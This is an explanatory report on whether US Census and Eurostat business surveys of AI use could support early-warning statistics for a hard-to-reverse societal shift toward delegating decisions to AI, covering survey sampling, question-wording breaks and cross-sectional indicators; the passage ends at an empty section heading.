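# Can existing data on AI adoption support early-warning statistics across firms, regions and countries?

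## What would a warning based on comparing many units need from its data?

An early-warning signal is a statistic that changes before a system shifts abruptly from one state to another. Ecologists and climate scientists have worked on such signals for about two decades, for systems such as lakes, forests, drylands and coral reefs. Some researchers now want a similar early warning that a society is handing decisions to AI systems in a way it will find hard to reverse. Statistical offices, AI developers and payment companies already publish figures on who uses AI. Whether those figures could support a warning depends on what the warning is for and how its statistics work.

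### The worry about a gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people. Voting and boycotts are the visible means of control, but firms also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI systems come to do this work better or more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals, so each gradually hands over more to AI. One institution also cannot easily correct another. A government that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens out of the proceeds no longer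 depends on the citizens' own taxes, so it can ignore them much as states that live off oil revenue can ignore their publics. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This is an argument from incentives. It contains no estimate of how far the process has gone, and critics dispute its premises. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume, openly or not, uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and they want early-warning indicators for dangerous feedback loops. One of the open research questions they list is what the key thresholds or tipping points are, which presumes that some exist. If they are right about irreversibility,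 figures that document the loss afterwards would be of little use, which is why statistics that change beforehand matter.

### Slow recovery, and why the record is too short

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) explains this effect, called critical slowing down, with a picture much like a ball in a bowl. After a push, the ball rolls back to the bottom, but it takes longer in a shallower bowl because the sides pull on it less. If the bowl becomes shallow enough, the same push moves the ball out for good. An observer can detect the slower recovery from the ball's movements without seeing the bowl. As recovery slows, each reading in a record kept over time resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation),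 and the readings vary more widely around their average (rising variance).

Researchers have already tried this on the spread of electric cars. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) tracked electric cars' share of advert views on Auto Trader, a British car-selling website. Fuel shortages and jumps in petrol prices made the share spike. It took more than six times as long to settle after the June 2022 spike as after the November 2020 one, and both autocorrelation and variance rose over the whole period. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only five spikes and the spikes themselves raised both measures. According to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026), researchers including Lenton have since found similar patterns in the market share of conventional cars in Europe and China.

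The Auto Trader study had about 2,000 daily readings, from the start of 2018 to July 2023. It calculated each value of autocorrelation and variance from a two-year window of about 730 readings, and slid that window along the series to get the trend.

Public data on AI use contain far fewer readings. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. A survey run every two weeks from that day, the same frequency as the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), would have completed about 105 waves, or rounds of data collection, by December 2026. It would need 28 years to fill a single window of 730 readings. Shorter windows are possible, but they make the estimates noisier, and an analyst still has to slide the window far enough to see a trend.

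Short data series are one problem, and the speed of AI adoption is another. The usual tests assume that pressure on the system builds slowly while small disturbances come and go quickly. Boulton and colleagues could therefore subtract a smooth trend and study what was left. AI models improve within months and their use rises steeply, so in a short series a slow recovery from a disturbance is hard to distinguish from the rising trend.

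### Many units at one time

Short records from many units (firms, industries, regions or countries) might substitute for one long record. Suppose small shocks keep pushing a few thousand firms away from their normal levels. When firms recover quickly, nearly all of them will be close to normal on any given day. When they recover slowly, more of them will still be recovering. A researcher can therefore look for slowing recovery using a single reading from each unit. A statistic computed across many units at one time is called a cross-sectional indicator. Ecologists usually call it "spatial" because their units are patches of ground.

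Variance across units describes how widely they scatter around their average. It should rise near a tipping point, for the reason just given.

Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution across units is. Units that have moved towards the alternative state return most slowly, so the distribution should grow a longer tail on that side. If the alternative is heavy delegation to AI, the tail would consist of firms that have delegated far more than their peers, and skewness would rise. Skewness falls when the alternative is bare desert, because the tail then consists of places with unusually little vegetation. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) reverses the sign where necessary so that a rise always indicates an approaching tipping point. With AI, a long upper tail could also appear without an approaching tipping point, because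 any new technology starts with a few heavy users and many non-users.

Spatial correlation describes whether neighbouring units are in similar states. The standard measure is Moran's I, which is large and positive when they are. It should rise near a tipping point, because each unit's tendency to return to its own usual state weakens and its neighbours influence it more. Neighbours can be any linked units, whether or not they share a border. For firms, they could be suppliers and customers. If the units barely influence each other, there is no reason to expect the rise.

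The indicators come from ecology. Dakos and colleagues credit the work on variance and skewness across space to Guttal and Jayaprakash (2009), and the work on spatial correlation to a 2010 paper by Dakos and others. In *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014) combined the available indicators into one procedure and tested it on simulated vegetation. In a simulation that recorded the amount of plant matter at each spot, variance and correlation between neighbouring spots rose as the system neared collapse and skewness fell, as theory predicts. But variance dropped just before the collapse in a simulation that recorded only whether vegetation was present. This exception matters for AI because many surveys ask a yes-or-no question.

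Kéfi and colleagues also make clear that a warning needs more than one snapshot. They computed each indicator on ten snapshots at successive stages of degradation and looked for a trend. They also had to test whether each value exceeded what chance would produce. Shuffling the units among their positions provides a fair comparison for spatial correlation, but it doesn't change variance or skewness, so those need a different test. The indicators can also move for reasons unrelated to any tipping point, such as conditions becoming more uneven from place to place or units mixing more. Tests on real landscapes were scarce when they wrote. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recounts one of the better-known field results, which concerns the sizes of vegetation patches in Mediterranean drylands, but it is hard to say what the equivalent of a patch would be among firms.

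Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, expect spatial indicators to outperform time-series ones in principle because they use more information. But *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) tests five indicators on five networks and finds that their behavior depends on the network and on what is pushing the system. Its calculation also lets the system settle before each snapshot. AI use has not settled anywhere, so part of the variation between firms at any moment reflects which firms started earlier.

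### Does delegation have a tipping point?

This kind of warning assumes that firms return to a stable level of delegation to AI after a disturbance, unless they are pushed past a threshold. Nobody has shown that such a threshold exists. Delegation means leaving a task or decision to AI, with little or no human input or checking. It could climb steadily as AI gets better and cheaper, then level off at a point set by costs. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could produce such a climb. The result might still be harmful and hard to undo, but no slowing of recovery would come before it, because nothing was pulling firms back to an earlier level.

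The case for a tipping point rests on models in which people lose skills they stop using. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model one learner who delegates a fraction of a stream of similar tasks to AI. Skill grows with practice and decays without it. If the fraction is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. If the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better and less whenever it does worse, the learner can end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation.

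With their default numbers, the outcome depends heavily on whether the learner can choose how much to delegate. The AI's skill is half the maximum, and decay has twice the weight of practice. A learner who must delegate exactly one third of the tasks ends up at half the maximum skill and stays there. If the same learner can adjust freely, that point becomes unstable, so slightly more delegation leads to the lowest skill level and slightly less leads to the highest.

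Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations, add social pressure to delegate, and simulate a whole population. They score AI capability as a fraction of expert human performance. Average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, and falls to 0.16 by the time AI capability reaches 0.90. In the equations alone, the safe state disappears only when AI capability reaches 1. Human capability collapses earlier in the simulation because random fluctuations push people out of the safe state.

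In those equations, a small amount of delegation near the safe state dies away at a speed proportional to the gap between AI capability and 1. At a capability of 0.85, where the simulated collapse is steepest, this recovery would still run at 30 percent of its speed at 0.5. There would be some slowing to detect, but recovery would be far from stopping when the collapse came, and nobody would know beforehand how much slowing meant that a collapse was near.

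Neither model is evidence about a society. Huang and Vishnoi's model describes one person, and they present it as a qualitative account. Park and colleagues fit theirs to data, but each of their four cases of lost skill (students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots) supplies one observation to fit one adjustable number, so any model could match it. Their larger test, on school mathematics scores in 15 countries, uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on their scale in March 2023, so either AI has passed the threshold and the decline is slow, or benchmark scores are a poor guide to when people stop doing things for themselves.

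Good data on AI use would not be enough to establish whether a tipping point is approaching. Dakos and colleagues found that early warnings performed well in most of the published case studies they reviewed, but a study that starts from a known transition is more likely to find a warning before it. They also note that the same signals appear before some smooth changes and that some tipping points arrive without them. Variance across firms could therefore rise without a tipping point or stay flat before one. Boulton and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking for independent evidence, which they had from Norway, where the car market had already tipped to electric. There is no comparable case for delegation to AI.

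### What a figure about AI records

Even if that doubt is acceptable, another difficulty is that figures on "AI use" measure quite different things. A hypothetical firm makes the differences easier to see.

In January, clerks at Tarn Freight, a haulage broker, start drafting emails with a chatbot. This counts as adoption, which means that a firm or person reports or shows any use of AI in a stated period. In April the manager starts delegating by letting an AI system quote prices to customers without anyone checking them first. In July, after a run of underpriced jobs, she gives pricing back to the staff. A statistician who asked Tarn in each of those months whether it used AI would have recorded "yes" all three times. Those answers would miss that the firm was pushed away from its normal level and recovered, which is the kind of event that early-warning statistics need.

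Exposure is an estimate of how far software could take over the work done in a job or place, whether or not it has done so. Researchers might rate a broker's clerical work as highly exposed. Tarn would have had the same rating in January, April and July, and in the year before it bought any AI. Exposure may help predict where delegation will spread, but it cannot show that delegation is spreading.

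The analysis also depends on whether data collectors return to the same firms. A panel observes the same units repeatedly, so Tarn answers in April and again in July, and an analyst can see how quickly it returned to its old habits. A repeated cross-section draws different respondents in each wave. Tarn answers in April, another broker answers in July, and the analyst can follow only the average for freight brokers. That average can hide changes within firms, because one firm's increase in AI use cancels another's decrease, but it still moves when something affects the whole trade at once, such as a price cut by an AI company. An analyst with a repeated cross-section can therefore treat industries or regions as the units and test whether their averages are diverging, but cannot track the individual firms inside them.

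### Five requirements

A source of data that could support a warning would have to meet five requirements.

1. It covers enough comparable units. A few extreme cases can swing the skewness of a small group, and units that differ for lasting reasons, as a bank differs from a bakery, scatter widely however fast they recover. The number that counts as enough varies with the indicator. Complete coverage is not essential: *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* also computes variance over a subset of "sentinel" units.

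2. The figure for each unit carries little error. Sampling error, the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises because only some units answered, adds scatter of its own. If a statistical office cuts its sample, variance across regions will tend to rise although no firm has changed its behaviour. Spatial correlation will tend to fall, since independent errors make neighbours look less alike.

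3. Waves come more often than the recovery takes. Tarn took its pricing back within three months, and a yearly survey could have missed the whole episode; Boulton and colleagues counted recovery in days. Analysts summarise recovery with a persistence coefficient, the share of a unit's deviation from its normal level that remains one wave later. When waves are too far apart, that share is near zero whether recovery is slowing or not.

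4. The questions and methods stay the same. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* (2026) lists differing sensors, seasonal swings and changing noise among the things that can hide a real loss of stability or imitate one. In a survey the wording does the job of the sensor. If officials replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with a list of familiar products, a firm like Tarn may switch from no to yes between one wave and the next, and so may most other brokers, which would look like neighbours moving together.

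5. The variable tracks delegation. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), a study of tipping in physical systems, concludes that early warning "is inseparable from the choice of what is measured". A large, precise and frequent panel on adoption could satisfy every other requirement and still show Tarn as an unchanging yes. A record of who set its prices would have moved in April and again in July.

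## What do the US Census Bureau's business surveys provide?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in two surveys. The Annual Business Survey is very large, but its results take years to appear. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) produces new figures every two weeks, more often than any other federal survey of its kind. The Bureau developed the BTOS from a survey of small businesses it set up during the pandemic, and still labels BTOS results experimental.

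### Who receives the questionnaire

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines the target population as nearly every business that has employees and takes in at least $1,000. The main exceptions are farms, railroads, the Postal Service, the central bank, investment funds, religious organisations, private households and government. Without government, the survey cannot show officials handing work to AI, which is part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The survey also leaves out businesses without employees. John Haltiwanger, an economist who helped design the Bureau's AI questions, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that Americans are starting many more one-person businesses. His working hypothesis is that AI does some of the work these founders would once have hired people to do. If he is right, the survey misses some of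 the businesses that depend most on AI.

Once a year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses, roughly one in five of the country's six million firms. It samples separately from groups called strata, typically one industry sector in one state, such as transportation and warehousing in Ohio. Four sectors, including mining and utilities, each have a single nationwide stratum because many states have too few such businesses. The Bureau takes the same percentage from every stratum, so the sample has roughly the same mix of sectors and states as American business as a whole.

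Haltiwanger says 90 percent of American firms have fewer than 20 employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but 56.2 percent of employment, according to Federal Reserve figures that the trade site TechInformed reported. A survey that samples firms of every size at the same rate therefore includes very few of the large firms that employ most workers.

The Bureau then splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses each, with a similar mix of industries and places. It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks, four or five times in all. After a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample, and the businesses that were in it stay out for at least another year.

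Suppose Tarn Freight, the hypothetical haulage broker that let AI set its prices in April and took the job back in July, received its first survey request in early January. It would receive the next two around the start of April and the end of June, so a request every 12 weeks is roughly frequent enough for an episode like Tarn's. However, the published fortnightly figures cover six different sets of businesses in turn, and the same set appears again only at the seventh wave.

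### One reply in ten

Participation is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent for the 12 weeks from November 2025 to February 2026, when about 117,000 businesses answered, or about 19,500 per wave. If firms with 250 or more employees respond at the same rate as other firms, each wave includes only about 175 of them.

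Low response also means fewer repeated observations of the same firm. If businesses replied to each survey independently of whether they had replied before, only about 2,000 of one wave's 19,500 respondents would answer again 12 weeks later. The real number is probably higher, because some managers fill in surveys and others never do, but many firms that the Bureau contacts four or five times will have answered once or never.

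The Bureau gives more weight to the businesses that reply, to make up for missing replies. It starts from each business's sampling weight, which is about five if the Bureau sampled one business in five. It then corrects for response by state and size, using three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. If 2,000 businesses of Tarn's size in Tarn's state received a request and 200 replied, this correction would multiply each respondent's weight by ten. The Bureau then does the same by sector and size across the country. If a class has fewer than ten respondents, the Bureau merges it with another.

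The Bureau acknowledges that these corrections do not cover combinations of state and sector, so if freight brokers in Ohio are unusually reluctant to reply, they will be underrepresented in the Ohio figure. The weights also cannot correct for the bias that arises if AI use itself affects who replies. Businesses comfortable with new software may be more willing to complete an online form, and because nine in ten businesses do not answer, a modest difference in willingness could move the estimate by several points. This would have little effect on measured trends if the bias stayed constant, but a bias that changed over time could produce a false trend.

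Sampling error is easier to measure. The Bureau uses the delete-a-group jackknife, which divides the respondents into ten groups and recalculates the estimate with each group left out in turn. If the ten results are close together, the estimate doesn't depend much on which businesses were in the sample. In the standard version, the statistician squares each result's difference from the full estimate, adds up the squares, multiplies by nine tenths and takes the square root. This gives the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.

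At a national adoption rate of 24 percent, a simple random sample of 19,500 would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The actual standard error will be somewhat larger because some replies are weighted much more heavily than others. Because it is estimated from only ten groups, it is itself uncertain by about a quarter. This uncertainty hardly affects how to read a national percentage, but it matters more when estimating how much of the variance across states is sampling error, since that estimate depends on the standard errors.

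### Which groups of businesses the figures cover

The public files contain results for groups, not individual answers. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) lists the groups: states, the 25 largest metropolitan areas, industry sectors and subsectors, employment size classes, each sector split by size class, and each state split by sector.

Many of the state-by-sector figures, which look like the best material for comparing many units, are missing because they rest on too few responses. Fifty states and 19 sectors make 950 cells, so 19,500 respondents average about 20 per cell. Since the Bureau samples in proportion, a sector in Wyoming gets far fewer than the same sector in California. The Bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error exceeds 50 percent of the estimate. For example, if it estimates adoption in a cell at 10 percent with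 a standard error of 6 percentage points, the published file shows only the letter S.

A cell needs fewer respondents to meet the publication threshold when its adoption rate is higher. For a simple random sample, a cell with 4 percent adoption needs at least 96 respondents, while one with 24 percent adoption needs only 13. As AI spread, cells could therefore qualify for publication without any more replies, and those with the least AI would tend to qualify last. An analyst who calculated the variance across all published cells in 2023 and again in 2026 would be comparing two different sets of cells. It would be safer to use only the cells that the Bureau published throughout, although that means dropping many of the small and slow-adopting ones.

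Estimates for larger units have smaller errors but can still be too imprecise to detect changes over a few months. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) compares December 2025 with May 2026. In May, the adoption rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance. The Bureau found no statistically significant change in either sector over the five months, while national adoption rose by about two percentage points.

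State figures also leave out any business with establishments in more than one state, though it counts towards the national total. A supermarket chain that used AI to order stock in forty states would not appear in the figures for any of them. The Bureau likewise excludes businesses that operate in more than one metropolitan area or sector from the figures for those areas or sectors.

Leaving out multi-state firms hardly changes the state percentages. Large firms use AI most, at about 41 percent in autumn 2026 against 21 to 24 percent for firms with fewer than 50 employees, but each firm counts once and there are very few large ones. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees operated in several states, leaving them out would lower the average state figure by less than 0.2 percentage points. The omission matters more in terms of economic weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts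 adoption at 18 percent of firms, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. A state-level warning system built on BTOS would mostly track small local businesses. The firms left out of the state files make most of the "major corporate decisions" that Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor.

One advantage of omitting chains is that spatial correlation between neighbouring states is a little easier to interpret. A chain that installs the same software everywhere on the same day makes neighbouring states look alike even though neither has influenced the other.

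### A series with two breaks and a gap

The Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023, in three ways. Each version of the question covers the previous two weeks, and businesses can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know".

| What the Bureau asked about | Period | National share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | September 2025 | about 10% |
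| Nothing, because of the government shutdown | 6 October to 16 November 2025 | no data |
| AI in any business function | 3 to 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 5 to 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 19 October to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The figures under the first wording come from *AI and Employment*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), and from Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Bureau's results for each survey wave. Kent Applied dates each result by the two weeks the question covers, and the Bureau collects the answers over the following two weeks. The first figure after the shutdown therefore covers days when the Bureau was not collecting responses.

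The survey missed three waves because of the shutdown, and the Bureau did not collect the missing answers later. Three of the six panels were skipped, so half the sample went 24 weeks between requests instead of 12. When collection resumed on 17 November 2025, the Bureau introduced the new wording in the same wave. It therefore never used the two wordings at the same time, and did not measure how the same businesses would have answered both.

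The new question was much broader. Goldschlag points out that the old one left it unclear whether a business that used AI only to automate customer service should say yes. The Bureau says the old wording also did not cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The national share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent, and the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 12 percent in September 2025 to around 30 percent by February 2026, according to the software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Some of that increase is real growth over those months. But the change in wording clearly affected large firms more than small ones, so multiplying all the earlier figures by the same number would not make them comparable with the new ones.

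Combining responses to the old and new question wordings would also distort a variance calculation. Willison's chart by firm size shows a range of roughly 7 to 13 percent in September 2025, a spread of about 6 points, and 21.1 to 40.7 percent in October 2026, a spread of nearly 20. The Bureau's change in wording caused part of that increase. Poleg notes in a data page on business AI use that the national file carries the two wordings as separate series, and analysts should keep them separate.

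The broader question may be worse for measuring delegation. Tarn's manager would answer yes to it throughout. Under the old wording, she might have answered no in January, yes in April, when AI was setting prices, and no again in July. The old question was vague and missed a lot of AI use, but because it was tied to a firm's core work, it had some chance of detecting when AI use there started and stopped.

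### Dips that come from changing panels

Even when the question's wording stays the same, some of the change between waves comes from the survey's design. In Kent Applied's table, for example, 18.1 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in the first wave after the shutdown. The share was 21.4 percent in the next wave and stayed near 21 percent for the following four. It then fell to 18.6 percent in the fortnight ending 8 February 2026 and returned to 21.8 percent two weeks later. It dipped again to 20.2 percent in the fortnight ending 3 May, between readings of 21.9 and 23.7 percent.

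The three low readings are spaced 12 weeks apart, so they came from the same panel. Most likely, this panel happened to contain fewer health businesses that use AI, which lowered the figure each time it was surveyed. Someone searching the series for shocks and recoveries would find two sharp drops after the first wave, each over within two weeks, although probably nothing had happened in health care.

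An analyst can avoid this by averaging six successive waves, so that every panel counts once, as both Kent Applied and Willison do. Averaging removes the false dips but blurs any real event that lasts less than 12 weeks. The analyst can instead compare each panel only with itself, but this works for at most five readings, because the Bureau then replaces the sample.

Replacing the sample can also produce misleading changes in the figures. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, which Willison discusses, that appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. The Bureau had started collecting from a new sample on 14 July. With perhaps 175 large firms answering per wave, the change of sample alone could produce a drop of that size, even in a six-wave average. The following year's replacement had no visible effect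 on the national figure, which was 21.5 percent in the old sample's last wave and 21.8 percent in the new sample's first.

### What the change to "Super Intelligence" did

On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, to comply with Executive Order 14434. Businesses now say whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. At the same time, the Bureau replaced the examples of technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with examples of uses, including data analysis, marketing, customer service and pricing.

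The national share answering yes barely moved, from 24.6 percent before the change to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent after it. Different panels answered the last wave before the change and the first wave after it, so those two waves make a poor comparison. In health care, the share was 3 points lower in the second of them, at 24.6 percent, down from 27.6 percent. But the panel behind October's 24.6 percent had been at 23.5 percent when it answered the old question in the summer, so the share had risen among roughly the same businesses.

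The national figures can be compared in the same way. The first two panels to see the new wording rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points from the 21.8 and 22.4 percent they had reported 12 weeks earlier. Under the previous wording, the twelve available comparisons of a panel with itself showed rises of 0.2 to 2.4 points. This suggests that the new name did not discourage businesses from saying yes. However, the Bureau sends some first requests by letter and all later ones by email, so the mix of respondents may have shifted between summer and autumn.

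By contrast, a comparison with the earlier trend suggests that the new wording may have lowered reported adoption. Adoption had been rising quickly since July, and a straight line through the six waves before the change would have reached about 25.2 and 25.7 percent in the next two. The actual figures were 1.0 and 0.7 percentage points lower. The new wording might have lowered the figures by that much, growth might have slowed, or these panels might tend to report slightly lower adoption. Two waves are too few to tell, but they make an effect anywhere near the size of the November 2025 break very unlikely.

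The share of businesses that do not know whether they use AI may have risen by more than the yes share fell. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share rose to 13.9 percent under the new wording, and that nobody has established a link between the rise and the new name. Two figures under the old wording are lower, but neither is national. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 10.4 percent of businesses in the state did not know in the winter of 2025–26. In health care, 9.4 percent answered neither yes nor no in the last wave before the change.

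The timing of the rise is not enough to show that the new name caused it, because the examples changed on the same day. A manager who was sure that the firm used "voice recognition" may hesitate over "SI-powered data analysis" for reasons unrelated to the words "Super Intelligence". The Bureau could have tested this by giving half of one panel the old wording and half the new. With about 9,750 replies to each version, it would probably have detected a difference of two percentage points. Without that test, an analyst should start a third series in October 2026 and track "do not know" as a separate outcome, because leaving it out would make the yes share look higher whenever uncertainty grows.

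### Asking businesses what they expect

The Bureau also asks businesses whether they think they will be using AI in the next six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 21.6 percent said yes and 22.2 percent did not know. At that time, 17.9 percent were already using it.

These forecasts have been reasonably accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use had reached about that level by the end of June. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares industries' expectations with their actual use six months later, for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to what they had predicted. The BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions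 were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly by industry.

An error of two points is large relative to adoption for most of this period, which was low and changed slowly. Between the start of 2024 and September 2025, the national rate rose from 4.6 to 10 percent, or about 1.6 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have missed the national figure by less than two points on average. Growth rates are a harder test. According to TechInformed, businesses in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. They had expected nearly twice the growth that followed, although the error was only about half a point because the base was near 4 percent. The most recent expectations were closer, with over 20 percent of businesses expecting to be using AI and just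 over 21 percent doing so.

The question could still help an analyst distinguish slow recovery from the steep rise in AI use, because an industry's forecast from six months earlier is one estimate of its normal level of use. If a price rise pushed adoption below the forecast, the analyst could measure how long the gap took to close. This would work best in industries that forecast well, but professional services and finance, two of the heaviest users of AI, still underestimated the growth in their AI use in the latest comparison. Changes in the survey's wording also interrupt the comparison, because businesses that forecast their use of "AI" in the summer of 2026 will later report their use of "Super Intelligence".

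### The Annual Business Survey

The Annual Business Survey is much broader but much less frequent. McElheran and co-authors used the 2018 edition, which covered 850,000 firms and included five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to just over 18 percent.

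Measured AI use depends heavily on the survey question. BTOS found only 3.7 percent of businesses using AI in September 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT appeared. This was lower than the earlier survey's result, presumably because the questions differed rather than because American firms had stopped using AI. The earlier survey gave respondents a list of technologies that included warehouse vehicles, while BTOS used the general term and asked only about the last two weeks.

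The annual survey's AI questions have also changed between editions. The 2019 edition asked firms that had used AI from 2016 to 2018 why they did so. The Census Bureau's *How AI and Other Technology Impacted Businesses and Workers* describes the 2023 edition, which asked about effects on the workforce. In a filing about BTOS, the Bureau expected to publish annual results for the years up to 2022 in the autumn of 2024, a lag of about two years. The annual survey offers only a few snapshots, years apart and with different questions, whereas Kéfi and colleagues had ten comparable ones. It is more useful for recording which firms adopted AI early, and what kind of firms they were, than for early warning.

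### What researchers with access to confidential records can do

The law forbids the Bureau to release anything that could identify a business, but researchers on approved projects can use the individual records. This lets them study firms instead of industries or states. They can also link records across surveys, because the Bureau samples businesses for BTOS by federal tax number, as the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* explains.

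*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) uses detailed firm-level data, collected with the Bureau, on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. It finds that adopting industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first and raised performance later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The initial loss matters for early warning because it might lead a manager to abandon AI, as Tarn's did after its underpriced jobs. Two observations four years apart are far too few to measure how quickly firms recover from that loss. BTOS collects data more often, and Bonney and colleagues have already used its winter supplement to relate the breadth of a firm's AI use to the firm's performance.

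Researchers who rely on grouped data have a harder time. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared AI use with economic output. Using workers' reports grouped by industry and state, they found that output grew faster after 2020 where AI use was higher. They did not find the same pattern using BTOS figures grouped by industry alone. The two measures differ in who reported AI use, workers or businesses, as well as in level of detail. The BTOS waves they pooled, from the second quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, also span the November 2025 wording change.

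With the confidential BTOS records, a researcher could follow each firm through up to five answers at 12-week intervals, check its six-month forecast against its own reply 24 weeks later, and add back the multi-state firms. The core answers would still be only yes, no or do not know. The Bureau asks what AI does inside the firm, including whether it has taken over employees' tasks, only in occasional supplements, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. A firm in the earlier sample could have been selected again for the later one after its year out, so some firms may have answered both supplements. Between two and three thousand firms would have done so if the first supplement drew about as many replies as the second, one firm in five received the later survey, and one in ten of those replied.

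## What do Eurostat and other surveys of firms provide?

European statistical offices ask businesses about AI only once a year, but they use nearly the same questionnaire in around thirty countries. Response rates can also be much higher, with about two thirds of firms replying in Poland compared with one in ten in BTOS. The European figures are therefore better suited to comparing many countries at one time than to tracking any one of them closely over time.

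### A yearly survey with a common questionnaire

National statistical offices run the survey, which covers business technology in general. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, supplies the model questionnaire and publishes the results. A 2019 EU regulation provides the legal basis, and a further regulation each year specifies the data countries must send.

Eurostat (2025) defines the target population as enterprises with at least 10 employees and self-employed persons, though national offices may add smaller ones. In 2025 the EU had about 1.53 million such enterprises, of which about 46,000 (3 percent) had 250 or more people. The offices surveyed 157,000 of the 1.53 million. The survey leaves out farming, mining, finance, education, health care and government. Finance is one of the heaviest users of AI in the United States, so including it would probably raise the European adoption rates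 somewhat.

Firms count as AI users if they report using any technology on the survey's list. A table from Spain's statistics office, INE, lists seven: software that analyses written language, converts speech into a machine-readable form, generates written or spoken language, identifies objects or people in images, learns from data, automates workflows or assists in decisions, and moves machines. The item on workflows and decisions comes closest to delegation, but a firm can tick it whether the software makes a decision or only advises on it.

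The list of technologies seems to have grown. B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a newspaper report on Statistics Denmark's latest figures, mentions image and video generation, which is not among Spain's seven. Adding a technology to the list can raise the share of firms that use at least one, but cannot lower it, so a longer list may account for part of the recent growth in that share.

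Eurostat includes some questions only every second or third year to limit the burden on firms. Its table of AI use by country and industry, *Artificial Intelligence By NACE Rev. 2 Activity*, has figures for 2021, 2023 and 2024 but none for 2022. The 2025 and 2026 waves bring the total to five. The yearly questions will probably continue because AI use is an indicator for the EU's 2030 digital targets.

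Firms usually answer in the first half of the year and describe their situation at the time. The national offices send their results to Eurostat in the autumn, and Eurostat aims to publish in December. The 2025 results came out on 11 December 2025, at least five months after most firms had answered. If Tarn Freight had been a European company, it might have reported its automated pricing in April, but the figures would have appeared five months after the manager had taken pricing back from the AI.

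### Rates that differ eightfold between countries

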